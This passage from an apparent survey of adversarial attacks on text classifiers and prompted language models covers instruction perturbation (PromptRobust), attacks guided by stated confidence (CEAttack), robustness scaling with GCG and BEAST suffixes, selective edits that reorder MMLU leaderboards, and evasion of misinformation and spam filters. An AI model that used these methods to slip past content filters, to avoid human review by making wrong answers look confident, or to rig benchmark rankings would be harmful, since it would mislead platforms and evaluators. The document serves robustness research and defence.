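The wrapper needs a rule for extracting a label from the model's reply. If the model answers "Mostly positive, though the plot is thin", a rule that takes the first label word returns "positive", while a rule that accepts only one-word answers returns no label. If the tester counts a missing label as an error, an attack can succeed by changing the format of the reply without changing the model's judgement of the review. Replies with no label therefore need a separate count.

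A developer who runs an open model in-house can still get scores by comparing the probabilities the model gives to "positive" and "negative" as the next word. A commercial service may return only the reply, which limits an outsider to label-only search, and it charges for each call. TextFooler averaged 166 queries per text against BERT on MR. At that rate, attacking 1,000 reviews would take 166,000 paid calls.

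Language models usually pick each word at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. The same review can therefore get different labels on different calls, and an attack may count a chance error as a success. If a model mislabels a review 2 percent of the time regardless of wording, an attack that makes 40 queries has a 55 percent chance of getting at least one error (1 − 0.98^40). A tester can set the temperature close to zero, or resend each successful text several times to see whether the error persists.

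The tester must also decide which part of the prompt the attacker can alter. A chatbot user may write both the instruction and the text it applies to, but someone who posts a review controls only the review.

### Altering the instruction

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, attacked the instruction and left the texts alone. They first called their benchmark PromptBench, a name that now belongs to a broader evaluation library, which *PromptBench* (2023) describes and which includes the same seven attacks. For an instruction P and a set of texts x with correct answers y, the attack looks for the change δ that causes the most errors in total:

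maximise over δ: Σ L( f([P + δ, x]), y )

Here f is the model, L is the loss and [P + δ, x] is the altered instruction followed by the text. As with a universal trigger, one change has to work on many texts. The attack edits only the instruction, so the texts keep their correct labels as long as the altered instruction still describes the same task.

Zhu and colleagues adapted four familiar attacks, including TextFooler and DeepWordBug. Two other attacks add irrelevant material to the end of the instruction, and a seventh translates instructions written in six other languages into English. The table shows the average relative drop in performance over 13 datasets. For example, a fall in accuracy from 90 to 60 percent is a relative drop of one-third.

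| Attack on the instruction | Average drop |
|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 33% |
| TextFooler | 31% |
| Translation from other languages | 22% |
| TextBugger | 21% |
| DeepWordBug | 17% |
| Random strings of letters and digits | 12% |
| Phrases such as "and true is true" | 11% |

The drop in performance varied even more between models than between attacks. Performance fell by 69 percent for Vicuna and 51 percent for Llama 2, both with 13 billion parameters, but by only 13 percent for Flan-T5-large, which has 0.8 billion. It fell by 18 percent for ChatGPT and 8 percent for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure is probably too favourable, because Zhu and colleagues reused the instructions that had fooled ChatGPT. Searching for new ones on GPT-4 was too expensive, since each altered instruction took about 100 passes through a dataset. Adding three solved examples to the prompt reduced the average drop from about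 a third to 21 percent.

Zhu and colleagues wanted to imitate the typos and odd phrasings of ordinary users, and at least 85 percent of the people they asked found the altered instructions acceptable. But the search keeps the most damaging change it finds, so the table shows larger drops in performance than a typical typo would cause. The results are more useful as a warning to developers, who can try several wordings of an instruction before choosing one.

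### Stated confidence as a substitute for scores

Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, used a model's stated confidence to guide an attack when a service hides its scores. One prompt asks for several guesses at the label (20 for SST-2 and AG News). A follow-up prompt repeats the guesses and asks for the model's confidence in them, from "highest" (five points) to "lowest" (one point). A label's score is roughly its share of the points.

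Suppose a model makes four guesses about a review. Three are positive, with confidence "highest", "high" and "medium", and one is negative, with confidence "low". Ignoring some constants in the full formula, the positive score is 12/14, or 0.86. After a synonym swap, the model gives two positive guesses ("high" and "medium") and two negative ones ("medium" and "low"), and the positive score falls to 7/12, or 0.58. The label is still positive, so an attack that used only labels would detect no progress, but the lower score shows that the swap is worth keeping.

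CEAttack, by Formento and colleagues, chooses up to five words at random and tries synonyms for each, using the same counter-fitted embeddings as TextFooler. It keeps a swap if the score falls. A successful text must also have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original under the Universal Sentence Encoder. They tested the attack on the open models Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), using 500 texts per dataset and a temperature close to zero. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require some unstated reasoning. The last three columns of the table give attack success rates. TextHoaxer and SSPAttack are label-only attacks.

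| Victim | Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack | CEAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | SST-2 | 90.6% | 8.4% | 9.7% | 19.7% |
| Llama 3 | AG News | 61.6% | 19.4% | 26.7% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3 | StrategyQA | 60.2% | 24.7% | 29.7% | 45.7% |
| Mistral | SST-2 | 87.9% | 16.1% | 14.1% | 17.9% |
| Mistral | AG News | 66.0% | 26.4% | 20.0% | 38.3% |
| Mistral | StrategyQA | 59.9% | 26.2% | 31.0% | 39.3% |

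CEAttack had the highest success rate in every row, although its lead on SST-2 against Mistral was small. The high rates on StrategyQA are less alarming because the models got only about 60 percent of the questions right, when guessing would give about 50. Many of their correct answers were therefore probably close to guesses and easy to flip.

A model's stated confidence can help an attacker even when it is inaccurate. On StrategyQA, Llama 3's confidence ranked answers poorly, scoring 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.97 on SST-2. Yet CEAttack improved on the label-only attacks by more on StrategyQA than on SST-2. The attacker only needs the confidence to fall as the model gets closer to changing its answer.

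The saving in queries is less clear. On SST-2 against Llama 3, successful runs of CEAttack averaged 26 queries, compared with 83 for SSPAttack and 171 for TextHoaxer. Over all the texts, including those where the attack failed, CEAttack averaged 22 queries and SSPAttack 11. Each confidence reading also takes two prompts, so the number of prompts could be higher than the query count.

Formento and colleagues also attacked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, apparently on 100 texts per dataset. In the first two results columns of the table, the attack can try up to 20 synonyms per word. In the last column, it can try up to 50, ranks the words by deletion, and can change up to 20 words on AG News and 10 on SST-2.

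| Dataset | Llama 3 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 25.9% | 14.6% | 28.4% |
| AG News | 24.6% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| StrategyQA | 60.0% | 29.7% | 36.8% |

GPT-4o was harder to fool, but the attack's success rate on SST-2 nearly doubled when it had more options. That rate is based on about 100 texts, so its margin of error is plus or minus nine percentage points.

These rates are far below those for BERT. In tests by Guo and colleagues, TextHoaxer fooled BERT on about 91 percent of MR texts, whereas here it fooled Llama 3 on 8 percent of SST-2 texts. Guo and colleagues accepted much cruder texts, while Formento and colleagues rejected any below their similarity threshold, so these figures do not show that Llama 3 is eleven times harder to fool.

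Some texts that passed the threshold still have doubtful labels. One review called a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women", and the attack changed this to "a blithely serious heed at young women". Formento and colleagues consider the altered review positive, but the praise was in "refreshingly", and a reader might well call the new version neutral or negative. In a negative review, "persistently useless movies" became "persistently incongruous film", a much milder complaint.

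When Formento and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.7, CEAttack's success rate against Mistral on AG News rose from 38 to 78 percent, while ordinary accuracy hardly changed. Some of the extra successes may be chance errors that a repeated query would not reproduce.

Chen, Tang and Chen, in *Exploiting Prompt-induced Confidence for Black-Box Attacks on LLMs*, found that different prompt templates can produce very different stated confidence for the same prediction, and used this variation to guide an attack. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, showed that an attacker can distort the confidence itself. If a service sends low-confidence cases to a human reviewer, an attacker could try to avoid review by making a wrong answer look certain.

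### Model size and computing power

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models are harder to attack. They fine-tuned language models as classifiers instead of prompting them, replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that scores labels. This meant they didn't have to interpret written replies and could include very small models. They used the Pythia family, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion. The tasks included spam detection, IMDB reviews and choosing the more helpful or more harmless of two chatbot replies.

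All three of their attacks add tokens to the end of one text at a time:

- RandomToken tries ten random tokens, then another ten, until the label changes or the budget runs out.
- GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) starts with ten arbitrary tokens and improves them one swap at a time, using gradients to choose the candidates, much like the search for a universal trigger.
- BEAST builds a suffix of 25 tokens with a beam search that keeps seven candidates and needs no gradients.

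The suffixes cannot change the correct answer on two artificial tasks, which ask whether two strings match and which of two words is longer. For the other tasks, Howe and colleagues checked a random sample by hand.

Larger models were often, but not always, more robust. On IMDB, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost every review and the largest on fewer than 20 percent. On the spam task, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task size made no difference. Accuracy on unattacked text was a poor predictor of robustness. On spam, for example, the smallest Pythia model scored at least 98 percent and the largest at least 99.

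More computing power helped both attackers and defenders. An attack's success rate rose smoothly with the number of steps it could take. In adversarial training, Howe and colleagues added 200 newly attacked texts to a pool in each round and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the success rate from above 90 percent to below 20. In spam classification, a GCG attack on Pythia that used a millionth of the computation of the model's original training succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original training's computation, the attack succeeded less than 10 percent of the time.

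Training against GCG also protected the models against BEAST, a weaker attack, but was less effective when the attacker put the tokens somewhere other than the end of the text. When the tokens came 90 percent of the way through, large models kept most of their protection and small models kept less. No model was reliably protected when the tokens came at the start. A developer who tests only suffixes could therefore miss most of the remaining weakness.

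To compare attack and defence directly, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation A an attacker needs for a 2 percent success rate after the defender has spent D on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the results for each model size lie roughly on a straight line, which corresponds to

A = c × D^s

If s were 1, the attacker would have to double their spending whenever the defender did. On the spam task, s was below 1 for every model size. With s = 0.5, for example, the attacker needs to spend only 41 percent more when the defender doubles D. So at any fixed model size, the attacker has the advantage as both sides spend more.

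The lines for larger models were higher, so the attacker needed more compute for the same D. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. This extrapolates beyond any model they tested and assumes that neither attackers nor defenders find a more efficient method, although Howe and colleagues point out that GCG is an inefficient way to produce training examples.

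### Edits that lower one model's benchmark score

An attack on a benchmark can change which model looks best. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) edited questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, so that one model would get them wrong while others still got them right. They used 285 questions and allowed changes to the question and the instruction, but not to the answer choices.

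One evaluation used BAE and DeepWordBug in TextAttack with an extra constraint that accepts an edited question only if the target model answers it wrongly and the other models answer it correctly. The table shows accuracy before and after some of these attacks.

| Target | Attack | Target's accuracy | Other models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | BAE | 59% to 46% | Qwen2-7B: 74% to 74%; Llama-3.1-8B: 69% to 71% |
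| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepWordBug | 69% to 63% | Qwen2-7B: 74% to 75%; Mistral-7B: 59% to 59% |
| Qwen2-7B | BAE | 74% to 58% | Qwen2-1.5B: 58% to 62% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | BAE | 69% to 59% | Llama-3.2-3B: 59% to 60%; Llama-3.2-1B: 45% to 45% |

After the edits, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model outscored a 7-billion-parameter one that had led it by 16 points. Whichever of Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B BAE targeted, that model's score fell the most of the three, even without the extra constraint. When BAE targeted Qwen2-7B, that model's score fell from 74 to 52 percent and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 69 to 60 percent, which put Llama ahead.

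The search discarded edits that made the other models fail, so their steady scores don't show that they are robust. The same attack aimed at one of them would probably have lowered its score instead. The experiment does show that models with similar scores fail on different wordings, and that a search can find wordings that make only one of them fail.

The constraint offers some protection against invalid edits. BAE often changes what a text means, but if other models still choose the original answer, the question probably still has that answer. The check is imperfect because the models may have memorized MMLU answers during training. Some of the target's errors may also be formatting errors. Dubrovsky and colleagues limited the model's reply to one token and counted any reply without a valid letter as wrong, and one of the edits they describe replaced the cue "Answer:" with "note".

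Dubrovsky and colleagues also trained a separate language model to write selective paraphrases, which lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 81 to 71 percent. Raising a favoured model's score was harder. Paraphrases that raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to 86 percent also cut Llama-3.1's by 16 points.

Whoever controls the wording of a leaderboard's questions can therefore change the ranking without changing the answer key. The original wording of a question may also favor one model by accident. But these edits came from a deliberate search, so they don't show how much ordinary rewording would change the scores. A leaderboard could measure that by testing every model on several independently written versions of each question and reporting how much the scores vary. Dubrovsky and colleagues also recommend independent audits and regularly replacing the questions.

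The same concern applies to benchmarks made from successful attacks. Adversarial GLUE, for example, puts BERT and RoBERTa at a disadvantage against models that were not used to select its texts.

### BODEGA and misinformation classifiers

Platforms have an obvious reason to test the classifiers that look for misinformation, because people who spread it want to get past them. BODEGA, a benchmark that *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) introduced, covers four such tasks:

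- recognising propaganda in single sentences;
- checking claims against evidence;
- detecting rumours in Twitter threads;
- identifying news articles written in a highly partisan style.

BODEGA accepts any classifier that a developer has wrapped with OpenAttack's classifier interface. It reports the overall results and prints every successful altered text with the changes highlighted, so a person can check them more easily.

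*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) explains how BODEGA scores an altered text:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the attack changed the classifier's prediction and 0 otherwise. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model trained to compare the meaning of two texts. Character similarity is based on Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. An attack that changes the prediction with a semantic similarity of 0.8 and a character similarity of 0.9 scores 0.72, and a failed attack scores 0. A high score means the classifier is vulnerable to the attack.

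Multiplying the three parts of the score prevents an attack from scoring well by replacing the whole text, but it hides the reason for a low average. An attack that succeeds on half the texts, scoring 0.72 on each, averages 0.36. So does an attack that succeeds on every text but scores only 0.36 on each because it makes much larger changes. The first might be more worrying for a fact-checker and the second for a spam filter, so the three parts are worth reporting separately.

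Neither similarity score guarantees validity. Changing "1998" to "1989" in a claim takes only two character edits but may make a true claim false, in which case a fact-checking model should change its answer. The character score also penalises a complete paraphrase that spreads the same rumour, even though someone spreading a rumour has no need to keep the original wording.

*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes a competition built on BODEGA, in which teams attacked BERT, RoBERTa and an LSTM that reads text in both directions. Because the teams tried to maximise the BODEGA score, their attacks could exploit weaknesses in its automatic measures as well as in the classifiers. The paper that introduced BODEGA also includes the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Google's open language model, so developers can use the same tasks to compare older classifiers with larger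 ones.

### A spam filter tested with fixed edits

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, fine-tuned DistilBERT to detect spam in text messages. On 558 test messages, the filter was 98.75 percent accurate. It caught 66 of the 71 spam messages and wrongly blocked two ordinary ones. The accuracy figure slightly overstates how well the filter worked, because letting every message through would have been 87 percent accurate.

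They then altered a small number of spam messages in fixed steps, replacing letters with digits, as in "netw0rk cust0mer", adding spaces, and finally adding a polite phrase such as "Thanks for your time." In the messages they show, the filter's classification never changed from spam to not spam. One message that the filter had originally missed became easier to detect after the letter changes. When they added a text normalisation step before classification, the filter missed that message again.

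This is weak evidence that the filter is robust, as Hummel and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment added one short phrase that nobody had chosen for its effect, and the edits did not depend on the filter's response, so nothing directed them towards its weak points. Spammers who could query a filter would do better. Lowd and Meek's good-word attack, for example, could use feedback from the filter to choose its words.

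A stronger test would run DeepWordBug and a good-word attack on all 66 messages that the filter caught. With so small a sample, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4 percent even if every attack failed. But Chen, Gao and colleagues found with the SpamAssassin emails that spam filters can be hard to fool even with a real search.

### Applying older results to current systems

How well the results from 2019 to 2021 apply today depends mainly on the type of classifier. TextFooler and PWWS were designed to attack the kind of model that a fine-tuned BERT or DistilBERT is, so a company that still filters messages with one should expect similar weaknesses. Research on such models continues. In 2026, Singh and colleagues reported that GAversary cut one classifier's accuracy from 76.8 to 5.8 percent, though it changed nearly twice as many words as the attacks they compared it with.

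The results of Howe and colleagues show that size alone has not solved the problem for larger fine-tuned models, but they cover added suffixes and don't give a success rate for synonym swaps. The old percentages are of little use for prompted models. TextFooler had a success rate of about 90 percent against BERT, and CEAttack had one of 15 to 28 percent against GPT-4o on SST-2, but the two attacks used different searches and filters. Measuring how much of the gap is due to the model would require running the same attack with the same filters on both models.

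The ranking of attacks may not carry over to newer models either. In TextAttack's tests on BERT and SST-2, DeepWordBug succeeded more often than BAE. In most of the comparisons by Dubrovsky and colleagues, BAE did more damage than DeepWordBug, and they suggest that newer models cope better with typos. This explanation is tentative because the tasks differ as well as the models.

The prompted models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the attack success rates should not replace tests of the models that companies deploy in 2026. Liu and colleagues' suffix attack on the commercial model Jev provides some evidence from a newer system, but it relied on the probabilities that Jev returns with each answer. A service that returns only text would be harder to attack this way.
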